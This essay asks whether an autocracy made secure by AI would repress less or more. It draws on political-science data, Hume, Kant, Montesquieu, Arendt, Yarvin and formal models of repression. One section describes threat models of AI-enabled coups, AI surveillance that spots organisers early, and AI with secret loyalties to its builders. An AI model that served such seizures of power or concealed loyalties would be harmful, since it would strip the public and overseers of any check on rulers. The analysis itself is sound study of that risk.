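# Would an autocracy made secure by AI loosen its control or tighten it?

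## What it would mean for AI to make an autocracy secure

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a government whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections. A coup, an uprising or a foreign enemy can still bring them down, and every ruler eventually dies. A ruler is secure, or has what political scientists call job security, when none of those three threats is likely to bring him down. In the past few years, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI could make some rulers far more secure than any before them, because machines might do the watching, policing, fighting and producing that used to require willing people. An AI-secured autocracy would be one whose rulers had gained this kind of security.

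A ruler made secure by AI might loosen control. On this view, dictators jail and censor people because they fear the population. Repression is expensive and loses them goodwill, so a dictator with nothing to fear would mostly stop. On the opposite view, control would tighten, because rulers use whatever control they can get and the fear of revolt was one of the few things holding them back. Or control might change form, with fewer beatings and shootings and much more surveillance.

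### How autocrats lose power

The standard count of how authoritarian leaders are forced out comes from the political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). It covers every authoritarian leader who left office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a regular procedure such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or an inheritance. There were 316, and Svolik could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not the insiders were soldiers, so the 205 include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

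Insiders are dangerous because no ruler personally holds enough force to govern. The ruler controls the people who control the means of coercion, and those people have interests of their own (McGovern 2016, *Dictators Who Dominate*). Building up an army against the public also arms men who could turn on the ruler. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright 2022) gives the example of Iraq in 1958, where units that the monarchy had mobilised to support the king of Jordan marched on Baghdad, and the plotters executed the royal family. Under these conditions, autocrats' median tenure is three and a half years, and only about one in ten reaches twenty, according to McGovern, who uses Svolik's data.

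Autocrats who last have usually become too powerful for their allies to remove. Svolik calls a ruler an "established" autocrat once he has taken so much power that his inner circle can no longer credibly threaten him. Such a ruler may die in office, as Stalin did of a stroke, or fall to an uprising, as Muammar Qaddafi did. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) found that among leaders who had ruled for twenty years or more after the Cold War, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and only 10% fell to coups.

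Coups have become rarer for autocrats in general. In the 1960s and 1970s they accounted for about half of all exits, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, and for less than 10% in the decade to 2012, while the share of revolts tripled from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. (These shares are not comparable with Svolik's 68%, because they include rulers who died or left by regular procedures, and because "coup" here means a seizure of power by the military.)

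Insiders still matter. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse the protesters in Bucharest. The protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, when crowds bring down a long-serving ruler, it is usually because the security forces declined to protect him or stepped in to remove him. Crowds have also been succeeding less often. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl 2026) cites success rates for nonviolent movements of more than 65% in the 1990s and 34% after 2010.

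Autocratic regimes usually survive the ruler's death. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime lasted through the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016).

### How AI could close each route

An uprising needs thousands of people to find out that others are willing to join, and to agree on a time and place. Software that reads messages, recognises faces and links travel and payment records could pick out the organisers while there are only a handful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their work, suggests that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. Generals plotting a coup also have to talk to one another, so the same tools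 would work on them.

If a crowd formed anyway, the ruler would need someone to disperse it, and this is where Ceaușescu failed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that drones and robots able to replace soldiers completely could obey a single person. Such a force would have no relatives in the crowd. The absence of ambitious colonels would matter more, because many autocrats have been removed by their own side.

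Civilian elites such as ministers, governors and judges also threaten a dictator, because they build up followings and learn secrets. Past dictators dealt with this by purging them. McGovern argues that a purge raises the risk of a coup in the short run but lowers it in the long run for dictators who survive. Replacing officials with AI would be another way to lower the long-run risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that AI systems, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases", and do not defy orders out of personal conviction. But the human officials might see their replacements coming and move against the dictator first.

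Ordinary people also have power over the state because it lives off their work. They pay taxes and they can strike. Davidson and colleagues think that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. Rentier states, whose governments live mainly on oil or similar income, are already a partial precedent for a state that depends less on taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elites and the army loyal. A state that drew its revenue from automated industry would be in much the same position.

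Foreign enemies and a ruler's old age are harder to deal with. An article on stable totalitarianism by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes how an AI-driven military lead might hold off other states, and how a ruler could leave behind an AI instructed to keep pursuing his goals after his death.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. A government can imprison a disobedient official, but it cannot punish or frighten an AI agent, whose apparent loyalty is not real loyalty. Automation would also leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. The point about citizens seems weaker, because disaffected people threaten a ruler only if they can organise and if those ordered to shoot them hesitate, and AI might remove both conditions. Control is the more serious problem, because the preceding paragraphs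 all assume that the machines do what the ruler wants. Davidson and colleagues themselves warn of AI with secret loyalties, for instance to an executive of the company that built it. In that case, the insider threat would come from the people who build the AI instead of from soldiers.

As of late 2026, only the surveillance exists on any scale. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that already support authoritarian practices, such as merging mass data and repressing dissent in advance, and finds that these systems need not be especially accurate or advanced. No government has handed its army, civil service or economy over to machines. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that their scenarios required AI much more capable than existed then.

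### What could loosen or tighten

Repression is a state's use or threat of coercion to control what people say, organise or do politically. Researchers classify it in several overlapping ways.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical integrity violations | Killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment | Police beat a student in a cell until she names her friends |
| Civil liberties restrictions | Limits on speech, assembly, association, movement and the press | A city turns down every march that a trade union proposes |
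| Reactive repression | Coercion that answers open dissent | Riot police clear a square full of strikers |
| Preventive repression | Coercion that stops dissent from forming | An officer calls on a teacher before a sensitive anniversary and advises him to stay at home |
| Targeted repression | Coercion against identified individuals | Border guards take away one blogger's passport |
| Indiscriminate repression | Coercion against whole groups or places | The government cuts off mobile internet across a province |

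The officer's visit is preventive and targeted, and it restricts the teacher's freedom of assembly. Governments combine these methods with co-optation, which means offering jobs, money, services or a share in decisions in return for support. For example, they might give the leader of a troublesome union a seat in parliament.

An autocracy can loosen some kinds of control while keeping or tightening others. Suppose a ruler installs software that reads everyone's messages. Crowds no longer form, so his police stop firing on them. He lets people complain online about potholes and even ministers, but still forbids any club or association that the state does not run. Violence has fallen and speech is somewhat freer, but organisation is as restricted as before and people have less privacy than ever. An index that counted only killings and prisoners would record a clear improvement. Anyone who predicts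 that a secure ruler will relax control therefore has to specify which of these four areas they mean, because evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

An autocracy may tighten control without using more violence. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expected rulers who feared revolt to respond mainly by restricting political and civil liberties, citing Russia's "foreign agent" law as an example. Chin and colleagues argue that security forces filled with a dictator's personal loyalists do more to prevent protests and are also more willing to use violence if one breaks out. People who know this stay at home, so a year without shootings in such a country may reflect fear of being shot rather than looser control.

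### Absent threats and suppressed threats

When a ruler has seen no serious protest in twenty years, the threat to him may be absent or merely suppressed. It is absent if he could dismiss his secret police and stay in power, because hardly anyone wants him gone or because those who do have no means of removing him. If he would lose power by the end of the year without the police, the threat is suppressed. The two situations look alike from outside, and dismissing the police to find out which one holds would risk the ruler's removal if the threat were only suppressed.

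Chin and colleagues report that nearly 60% of autocratic regimes never faced a major nonviolent campaign, and that such uprisings occur in less than 4% of years under autocratic rule. Coercion plainly explains some of that quiet. In Turkmenistan, Saparmurat Niyazov purged the elite inherited from the Soviet period and gave key security posts to members of his own clan. When a few hundred people protested in July 1995, his forces dispersed them before the protests could grow. He became president for life in 1999 and died in office in 2006, and his successor kept the same arrangement.

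Long tenure doesn't show that a ruler has nothing to fear either. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression rises towards the end of long reigns, however they end, and that it rose most under rulers who died in office. Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan answered the Andijan protests of 2005 with violence, and Lansana Conté's forces in Guinea killed at least 30 protesters in 2007. Both men died of natural causes in power, so they would rank among the safest autocrats of their time if judged only by how they left office.

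Researchers can try to get around this by looking at what the ruler believes. The political scientist Alastair Smith (2022) uses leaders' beliefs about the risk of a coup or a mass revolt, which is better than only recording whether one took place. This still does not settle the matter, since a ruler may think the risk is low because his police are so thorough.

The ruler may also misjudge how much support he has, because frightened people profess views they do not hold, which is known as preference falsification. A civil servant may applaud the leader at a rally and curse him at dinner, and the advisers who write his briefings often hide their views too. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that long-serving personalist rulers (those who have concentrated power in their own hands) surround themselves with yes-men, lose touch with the public and make mistakes. Ceaușescu's own government called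 the rally at which a crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him, so that he could condemn riots in another city.

The argument that a secure dictator can safely relax holds when the threat to him is absent. If the threat is only suppressed, relaxing the coercion would bring it back. The effect of AI therefore depends on which of the machines described above he relies on. Surveillance on its own only suppresses the threat, so he is secure only while it continues. Autonomous weapons and automated production come closer to removing the threat, because people could meet, publish and march but would have no soldiers to win over and no labour worth withholding. A ruler with all of these could leave the opposition alone because it was harmless, but he could also keep reading its messages, since by then that would take almost no effort.

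## Philosophers' arguments about secure rulers and liberty

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that a ruler with nothing to fear can leave people alone, and the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion in 1784. Both had real kings in mind, so their claims can be partly checked against history.

### Hume on France

In "Of the Liberty of the Press", Hume tries to explain why Britons could openly criticise their government in print when nobody else in Europe could. He claims that an absolute monarchy and a pure republic resemble each other more than either resembles a mixture of the two. The king of France has no cause for suspicion (Hume's word is "jealousy") because law, custom and religion keep his subjects satisfied, so he tends to allow them a good deal of freedom of speech and action. In mixed governments, each side has reason to watch the other.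 Hume's example is Rome under the emperors. He attributes the emperors' cruelty mainly to their fear of the great families, who resented obeying a house that had recently been no grander than their own.

*Of Civil Liberty*, another of Hume's essays, compares two chief ministers. Sejanus, who ran Rome for the emperor Tiberius, could plot to dethrone the Caesars. Cardinal Fleury, who ran France for Louis XV, could not have hoped to replace the Bourbons even if he had been wicked. So the French king was safe from overthrow by insiders, who by Svolik's count remove most autocrats.

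The liberty Hume saw in France did not include freedom of the press, which he thought only Britain had. The king he describes is safe because his subjects are content, but AI might keep a ruler secure even if everyone hated him.

French history supports part of the argument. After a servant named Robert-François Damiens stabbed Louis XV in January 1757, the frightened king tightened control, and that April he threatened death to anyone who wrote or printed attacks on religion or royal authority. But Louis XIV had outlawed Protestant worship in 1685 because he wanted his subjects to share one faith, even though he had little to fear from the Protestants, who had lost their fortresses and armies in 1629. Perhaps 200,000 of them fled abroad, at some cost to the French economy. If religion helped to keep the French satisfied by the time Hume wrote, that was partly because Louis XIV had driven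 out or forcibly converted many Protestants.

### Kant on Prussia

Kant argues in "What Is Enlightenment?" that to learn to think for themselves, people need the freedom to use their reason in public. By public use of reason he means what someone writes as a scholar for the reading public. He says only one ruler in the world, meaning Frederick II of Prussia, grants this freedom, telling his subjects to argue as much as they like but obey. An officer must carry out an order but may later publish a criticism of it, and a taxpayer must pay a tax even if he has called it unjust in print.

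At the end of the essay, Kant argues that to be so tolerant, a ruler must be enlightened himself, must not fear imaginary dangers, and must have a large, disciplined army to keep the peace. He adds that a republic could not risk being so tolerant.

Frederick was less tolerant than this suggests. The playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing complained in a letter of 1769 that freedom in Berlin meant freedom to publish as many foolish jibes at religion as one liked. Anyone who spoke up there against exploitation and despotism, he wrote, would soon discover which country in Europe was the most slavish. Frederick had little religion of his own, so he lost nothing by allowing jokes about it.

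Frederick the Great's death in 1786 provides a better test of whether secure rulers allow more liberty. His nephew Frederick William II inherited the army and an uncontested throne, but he was pious. In 1788 his minister Johann Christoph Wöllner ordered the clergy to keep to orthodox doctrine and then tightened censorship. In 1794 the king reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion, and Kant promised to stop and kept quiet on the subject until the king died in 1797. The French Revolution had given kings something to fear by 1794, but Wöllner issued his edicts before it began. The army was still as strong as ever then, and the change was in the king's outlook.

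### Yarvin's locked weapons

Hume's king relies on contented subjects, and Kant's on obedient soldiers. In his blog series *Patchwork*, the American programmer Curtis Yarvin (2008), writing as Mencius Moldbug, tried to design a government that needs neither.

Yarvin would replace existing states with thousands of small countries, each owned by a company. A chief executive, the "Delegate", runs the country with unlimited power on behalf of the shareholders. Every weapon, down to the rifles, needs a code to fire. The shareholders hold the master key in pieces, so none of them can use it alone, and they must regularly renew the Delegate's authority to issue codes. If part of the army mutinies, its guns stop working, and even a small loyal unit can defeat it.

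Yarvin believes that such a government would have no reason to terrorise anyone. He argues that Stalin had to murder to stay in power because any of the old Bolsheviks could have taken his place. In other posts, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025), Yarvin blames terror on insecure title to power and says that an authoritarian state has "no reason to care" what its subjects think. On this account, the company would punish disorder but ignore its subjects' opinions.

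In this design, a majority of shareholders can dismiss the Delegate, the person in charge, at any time, and their key would disarm the troops of a Delegate who refused to go. Astral Codex Ten points out that this was Yarvin's protection against a dictator who went mad or turned out to be a sadist. Yarvin also relied on residents' freedom to move to a rival country and on the owners' interest in the value of their land. He argued that a country would ruin itself by locking its people in, and gave North Korea as the example. So he did not think security alone would make a ruler kind.

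Even with these safeguards, residents would be free only to think and say what they liked. The government would scan their irises, record their genes and know who was sitting in every car. Yarvin sees no harm in this because he thinks neither side threatens the other. People who could not earn a living, and whom no sponsor or other country would take, might spend their lives sealed in cells with access to a virtual-reality world. He expected San Francisco to have a few thousand of them at most, but if machines did most of the work, most of the population might be in this position. Profit gives the owners a reason to protect people only while those people are worth something to them, and the right to leave helps only people whom another country will accept.

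### Alexander's reply

Alexander's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) summarises the wider case for secure monarchs and then argues against it. Alexander added a note in 2014 saying that he no longer endorsed everything in the FAQ. In his summary, elected leaders pander and dictators oppress to stay in power, while a monarch who cannot lose power is free to govern well. Yarvin's example was Elizabeth I of England, who supposedly had no need to terrorise her subjects because only killing her could end her claim to rule. Alexander replies that this made her security more important to her but did not make her any more secure. She came to the throne after decades of rebellions and executions, and had herself been imprisoned in the Tower of London.

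Elizabeth also repressed dissent. Alexander points to her spies and to a law that made it treason to defend the pope's authority in England. He is wrong that she banned newspapers, because the first news-sheets in English came out in Amsterdam in 1620, seventeen years after her death. But she did control printing. A 1586 decree confined the presses to London and the two universities, and in 1579 the authorities cut off John Stubbs's right hand for writing a pamphlet against her plan to marry a French duke.

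All this is evidence against the claim that monarchs were secure, but not against the claim that security brings liberty, since Elizabeth was under threat and behaved as Hume would expect of a threatened ruler. Alexander even comes close to supporting Hume when he explains why old monarchies seem milder than Stalin's Russia. He suggests that police states ignore people who are too weak to be dangerous. Until about 1600, on his account, commoners had neither wealth nor useful weapons, and kings worried about the nobles. Once merchants had money and untrained men had guns, kings had to worry about everyone. AI that replaced workers and soldiers would return commoners to roughly the position they were in before 1600.

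### Montesquieu on fear

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French judge and philosopher Montesquieu seems to say the opposite. He distinguishes monarchy, where one person governs by fixed laws, from despotism, where one person governs by whim. A monarchy depends on its nobles' sense of honour, while a despotism depends on fear. He writes that moderate governments can relax without danger, but a despot who lowers his arm for a moment is lost.

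Montesquieu's reason is that a despot hands his whole power to the officials who govern for him, and since neither law nor honour binds them to him, only terror stops them from taking his place. Montesquieu therefore thinks that the humblest subject should be safe under the law, while the pasha, or provincial governor, should always be in danger of losing his head. A despot who had replaced his pashas with obedient machines would no longer have this reason to terrify anyone. Read this way, Montesquieu agrees with Hume that fear of removal causes repression, but he thinks despots can never escape that fear.

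Hume and Montesquieu disagree about why the king of France was fairly mild. Hume attributed it to the king's security, while Montesquieu attributed it to the nobles, clergy and law courts that limited the king's power. Montesquieu warned that a king who abolished their privileges would end up with either a popular state or a despotism. He tells how the Viscount of Orte, who commanded at Bayonne, refused Charles IX's order to massacre Protestants in 1572, writing that he had found good citizens and brave soldiers in the town but no executioner.

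An AI-secured ruler would be at least as safe as the Bourbons, but he might have no nobles who could refuse his orders. If Hume was right about France, such a ruler could be as mild as the Bourbons were, but if Montesquieu was right, the AI that made him safe would remove what had kept kings in check.

### Arendt on terror without opponents

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, directly challenged the idea that repression is a response to threats. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she observed that terror in Germany and the Soviet Union grew as opposition shrank, as though opposition had been "the last impediment to its full fury". On her account, ordinary dictators use terror to crush opponents and need it less once they have won. Totalitarian rulers, once their opponents are crushed, turn to "objective enemies", groups the ideology condemns regardless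 of what their members have done or thought.

She thought this terror was meant to remake human beings so that they could no longer act spontaneously, and she described the concentration camps as laboratories for the attempt. The terror did not obviously help the regime survive. The Nazis built extermination camps and transported millions of people to them in the middle of a war, when they were short of trains and building materials.

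The prewar record of the Nazi camps fits both Hume and Arendt. After the Nazis had crushed the left, the number of prisoners in the SS camps fell to about 4,000 in 1935, as one would expect of a regime that felt safer. It passed 20,000 in 1938, although organised opposition had not grown, as the police rounded up Jews, beggars and people they called "work-shy". Security seems to have brought some relaxation until the regime moved on to its larger aims.

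Arendt's argument holds only if the rulers knew that their opponents were beaten. A ruler may still believe in plots after the plotters are dead, which is why Yarvin and Arendt interpret Stalin's terror in opposite ways. Her argument also applies to few regimes. She considered Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union exceptional, and most autocrats have no plan to remake people.

### Motives other than survival

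Rulers have punished people for their opinions for several reasons besides protecting their power, which Hume, Kant and Yarvin all assume is the main reason.

| Motive | Example | What would change if AI made the ruler irremovable |
|---|---|---|
| Religious or political belief | Frederick William II silences Kant on religion | He would still want his subjects to believe, and could check more of them |
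| Remaking people | The Nazi camps, as Arendt understood them | Nobody could stop the attempt |
| Labour and money | Leopold II of Belgium makes Congolese villagers collect rubber | He might not need the workers, or have any reason to keep them alive |
| Injured pride | Henry VIII makes it treason to write offensively about the king | Insults would be harmless but just as annoying |
| Cruelty or whim | The emperor Caligula has spectators at the games thrown to the lions | He would no longer risk assassination, which is how Caligula died |
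| Order and morals | Yarvin's company tracks everyone to eliminate crime | Police could enforce many more rules |
| Officials' own interests | A police chief invents conspiracies to protect his budget | Machines without careers might not do this |

Only the last of these clearly weakens when machines replace people. For the rest, much depends on whether the ruler wants obedience or belief. Frederick II mostly wanted obedience, as Yarvin's shareholders would, and such a ruler could let people argue once arguing was harmless. Louis XIV and Frederick William II wanted their subjects to hold the right beliefs, and security only made this easier to pursue. Arendt thought totalitarian education aimed instead to destroy people's capacity to form any convictions, so even a sincere supporter was not safe.

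No one can know in advance which kind of person would end up with such power, but the odds of a benign ruler do not look good. Astral Codex Ten summarizes Yarvin's early posts as warning that a struggle for power rewards whoever wants power most. A ruler secured by AI would probably have won such a struggle. Even a ruler who wanted only obedience might care about public opinion, since people who believe in him need less policing and propaganda takes fewer resources than shooting people.

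Whether a ruler represses harmless opinions also depends on the cost. An eighteenth-century king who found satirical verses mildly irritating would hardly have paid a thousand clerks to hunt for them. If software could find every one for almost nothing, mild irritation would be reason enough to do it. Policing opinions took considerable money and effort, so Hume and Kant could assume that a king would not bother with harmless ones.

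Leopold's rule in the Congo is the hardest case for anyone who expects a secure ruler to be harmless. He held the territory personally, with overwhelming force, and ran it for profit. The result was forced labour, mutilation and killing, with a death toll that Alexander puts at between two and fifteen million. Alexander offers the colony as a real example of the sovereign company that Yarvin had in mind. The match is imperfect, because the Congolese had no rival country to move to and no shareholders could dismiss Leopold, but an AI-secured ruler might not allow those safeguards either. Leopold mistreated the villagers even though they were no danger to his throne in Brussels. His rule in the Congo ended in 1908, when Belgians horrified by the reports forced him to give up the colony, which nobody could do to a ruler whom AI had made irremovable.

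## Formal models of how much a ruler represses

Hume assumed that a king represses in proportion to his fear. Economists and political scientists have since built mathematical models in which a ruler weighs what he gains from repression against what he loses by it. *Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, 2018) traces this work to the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1987 that dictators mainly want to stay in office and often risk losing it.

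### A worked example

The following example is the author's own illustration and not a published model. A ruler chooses an amount of repression, r, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Vθe^(−r) + cr

V is what power is worth to him. The threat, θ, is the chance that he would lose power if he did not repress at all, and c is the price of one unit of repression. Since e is about 2.7, each extra unit of repression cuts his risk of losing power to a little over a third of what it was. The first term is the loss he can expect from being overthrown, and the second is what he spends to prevent it.

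He adds repression until the saving from each further unit, Vθe^(−r), which shrinks as r grows, equals the unit's cost, c. That happens at r = ln(Vθ/c), where ln is the natural logarithm. If Vθ is no greater than c, even the first bit of repression costs more than it saves, so he doesn't repress at all.

| Case | V | θ | c | Repression (r) | Risk of falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2% |
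| Threat falls tenfold | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 2% |
| Repression becomes ten times cheaper | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Both | 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.2% |
| Power becomes worth ten times more | 1,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.2% |

In this model, a ruler stops repressing when the threat to him falls tenfold, as Hume would expect. When repression becomes ten times cheaper, he uses twice as much of it and spends a fifth as much money. When both happen, he represses exactly as much as he did at the start. So whether a more secure ruler represses less depends on whether his security comes from a weaker threat, cheaper repression, or both.

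A ruler's risk of falling is a poor guide to how much he represses. If he represses at all, the risk is c/V however large the threat, because he responds to a bigger threat by repressing more until the risk falls back to a level he accepts. Three of the rulers in the table have a risk of 0.2%, but one of them represses half as much as the other two.

AI could change each of these quantities. Software that reads messages lowers c, automated factories lower θ, and robot soldiers lower both. The ruler's response then depends on which falls faster.

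Permanent rule might also raise V. A ruler who expects to govern for a century, in person or through an AI that carries on after him, has more to lose than one who expects to last three years. Repression itself can raise V, because a ruler with many victims has more to fear from losing office. In the model in Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), repression reduces the immediate threat but makes the ruler care more about keeping power, so he values loyal subordinates over competent ones. In Bove and colleagues' model, a richer country is a bigger prize for rebels as well as for the ruler, so the threat to him grows and he represses the population more.

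### Wintrobe's tinpot and totalitarian

The ruler in the example wants only to keep his job. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), the Canadian economist Ronald Wintrobe compares this kind of ruler, whom he calls a "tinpot", with a totalitarian one. A tinpot wants to stay in office as cheaply as possible and spend what is left on palaces, cars and Swiss bank accounts. A totalitarian wants as much power over the population as he can get.

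Both kinds of dictator get their power from a mixture of repression and loyalty. Caplan (1999), in a review of Wintrobe's later book, explains that dictators buy loyalty as some firms do, by paying supporters more than they could earn elsewhere, so that the supporters have something to lose. This works especially well in a dictatorship, where people have few ways to earn a living outside the government's control.

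Suppose the economy improves and people think better of the government. The tinpot now has more power than he needs, so he represses less and keeps the savings. The totalitarian had held back only because harsher repression would have lost him too much loyalty. He now has more loyalty, so he represses more. In a recession, both do the reverse. *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (Wintrobe 2001) covers two further types. Tyrants, who rule by repression with little loyalty, repress more in good times, as totalitarians do. "Timocrats", benevolent rulers whose people are loyal, repress less, as tinpots do.

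In these terms, Hume was describing rulers who want to keep their thrones and Arendt was describing rulers who want power over people, so both could be right about their own cases.

The historical evidence for the totalitarian half of the model is weak. Wintrobe argued that the Soviet Union relaxed when its economy did badly, but Caplan objects that this confuses how rich the country was with how fast it was growing. Wintrobe also claimed that China's growth had brought no relaxation, but Caplan points out that Mao's successors had ended much worse horrors. The Shah of Iran is an awkward case for the tinpot half. According to another review of the book, Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed* (1999), Wintrobe thought the Shah fell because he relaxed when the economy worsened, though the model implies that tightening would have served him better.

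Economic growth makes Wintrobe's rulers more secure by making people more loyal, but AI would mostly make repression cheaper. A tinpot needs a certain amount of power and gets it as cheaply as he can, so he would pay fewer supporters and repress more. The totalitarian could also repress further, because losing people's loyalty matters less once machines carry out his orders. So although the two rulers respond to prosperity in opposite ways, cheaper repression would lead both to repress more.

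### The dictator's dilemma

Repression may make it harder for a ruler to find out what people think of him. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Since people hide their views more when they are more afraid, Wintrobe inferred that a more powerful dictator knows less about his people and has more reason to fear them. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) gives a modern example. In 1988, after fifteen years of repressive rule in Chile, Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on extending his time in power that he had been confident of winning.

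If this dilemma were inescapable, even a very powerful ruler might have to let people speak freely to learn whether he was in danger. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Wintrobe's reasoning in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* by modelling it as a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither side knows whether the ruler is popular or unpopular, but both see a public sign, such as the mood at a rally. A popular ruler always gets applause, while an unpopular one sometimes gets it too, and more often the more repressive his regime is.

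The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising guarantees his survival but costs him something, though less in a repressive regime, where the forces are already on the payroll. Finally, the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

As a made-up example, suppose the ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, and the opposition will challenge him only if it thinks he is more than 40% likely to be unpopular. In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might get applause 10% of the time. Applause then means that the ruler is 81% likely to be popular, so the opposition doesn't challenge him and he needs no troops.

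In a moderately repressive regime, an unpopular ruler might get applause half the time, so a ruler who is applauded has only a 46% chance of being popular. At those odds, the opposition would challenge a ruler who had not mobilised troops. He can pay for troops he may not need, or save the money and survive only if the applause was sincere. He goes without troops if mobilising them would cost more than 54% of what office is worth to him. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceaușescu took this kind of gamble and lost.

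In a very repressive regime, where an unpopular ruler gets applause 90% of the time, he learns almost nothing from the applause. But mobilising is now so easy that he does it every time, so he is safe even without knowing what anyone thinks of him.

Rulers in the middle can improve their odds of survival by holding an election that they might lose. In the numerical example, the ruler always wins if he is popular, and he rigs the vote just enough to win 57% of the time if he is not. A victory is then convincing enough to keep the opposition at home, and his chance of surviving without troops rises from 46% to 77%. If he rigged the vote any further, a victory would no longer be convincing enough.

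Gehlbach and colleagues found that whether such elections reduce repression depends on how easily the ruler can build a repressive state. When it is fairly hard, a ruler without elections keeps repression low enough that applause is still informative, and elections let him repress more. When it is easier, elections can lead him to settle for a moderate level. The version published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), stresses that manipulating information in this way can lead to more repression.

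If the model lets the ruler make his regime as repressive as he likes, he chooses the most repressive one available. Mobilising then costs him almost nothing, and its payoff approaches that of holding power with certainty at no cost, which no other option in the model can match. This result depends partly on the assumption that building the repressive apparatus has no cost of its own, which AI might make nearly true.

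AI might also give the ruler information that his opponents lack. In the model both sides see the same applause, whereas a government that read private messages would know much more than the opposition about its own popularity. A popular ruler could then leave his troops in barracks. An unpopular one would sometimes do the same as a bluff, because opponents would take idle troops as a sign that he had nothing to fear. Surveillance could reduce the use of force in this way, though only against a population under constant watch. Others expect better information to make rulers more repressive. The political scientist Xu Xu, for example, argues that rulers use it to replace co-optation with targeted repression.

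### Rulers who gamble on open opposition

Some rulers have stopped repressing while they still had the police to continue. In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2019) try to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe let protests grow in 1989. Earlier communist governments in the region, or the Soviet army on their behalf, had crushed opposition in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981.

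In their model, the ruler first sets a level of preventive repression, from just above zero to just below one. This repression burdens anyone who does anything political, whether for or against him, because he cannot tell supporters from opponents in advance. In the spring of 1989, for example, the Bulgarian government allowed an environmental movement called Ecoglasnost to organise, thinking it less dangerous than a human rights campaign. By the autumn it was at the centre of the protests against the government.

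Two citizens, who stand in for the population, then decide whether to support the ruler, oppose him or stay at home. Each knows only her own opinion of him. He stays in power if nobody opposes him. If one citizen opposes him and the other does not support him, he falls. If one opposes him and the other supports him, the two citizens fight, and he wins with a probability fixed by the strength of the regime.

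Supporters have less reason to act than opponents because they keep what they have if nothing happens, while opponents get nothing unless they act. Supporters therefore tend to leave the ruler's defence to others, and heavy repression keeps them at home altogether. The ruler then survives only if the repression also deters opponents. Slantchev and Matush call this outcome despotic.

When repression is light, some supporters come out to defend the ruler because they see that he might fall. Slantchev and Matush call this outcome anocratic, a term for regimes somewhere between autocracy and democracy. A little more repression then hurts the ruler, because it always discourages his defenders and sometimes emboldens his opponents. So he does best by repressing either as hard as he can or as little as he can.

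The model compares a strong regime that would win a fight 85% of the time with a weak one that would win 60% of the time. Its equations give the following chances of survival.

| Ruler's choice | Strong regime | Weak regime |
|---|---|---|
| Repress at 0.65 | 76% | 76% |
| Repress at 0.40 | 58% | 58% |
| Hardly repress at all (0.015) | 68% | 52% |

If both rulers can repress at 0.65, both do. If their capacity falls to 0.40, the weak ruler represses at the new maximum, but the strong one does better by giving up repression almost completely and relying on his supporters, which is the wager in the paper's title. A small loss of capacity can therefore suddenly nearly end repression in the regime that looks sturdier.

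On this account, Mikhail Gorbachev caused such a loss in 1989 by refusing to send Soviet troops to prop up the governments of Eastern Europe. Erich Honecker of East Germany wanted to keep repressing, but his colleagues overruled him. Most of the region's other rulers decided to open up politics, then discovered that hardly anyone would defend them. Days before the Polish elections of June 1989, the Communist Party's Central Committee was discussing how the West would react if the opposition failed to win a single seat. The opposition won all but one of the seats it could contest. 37% of voters stayed home in the first round and 75% in the second.

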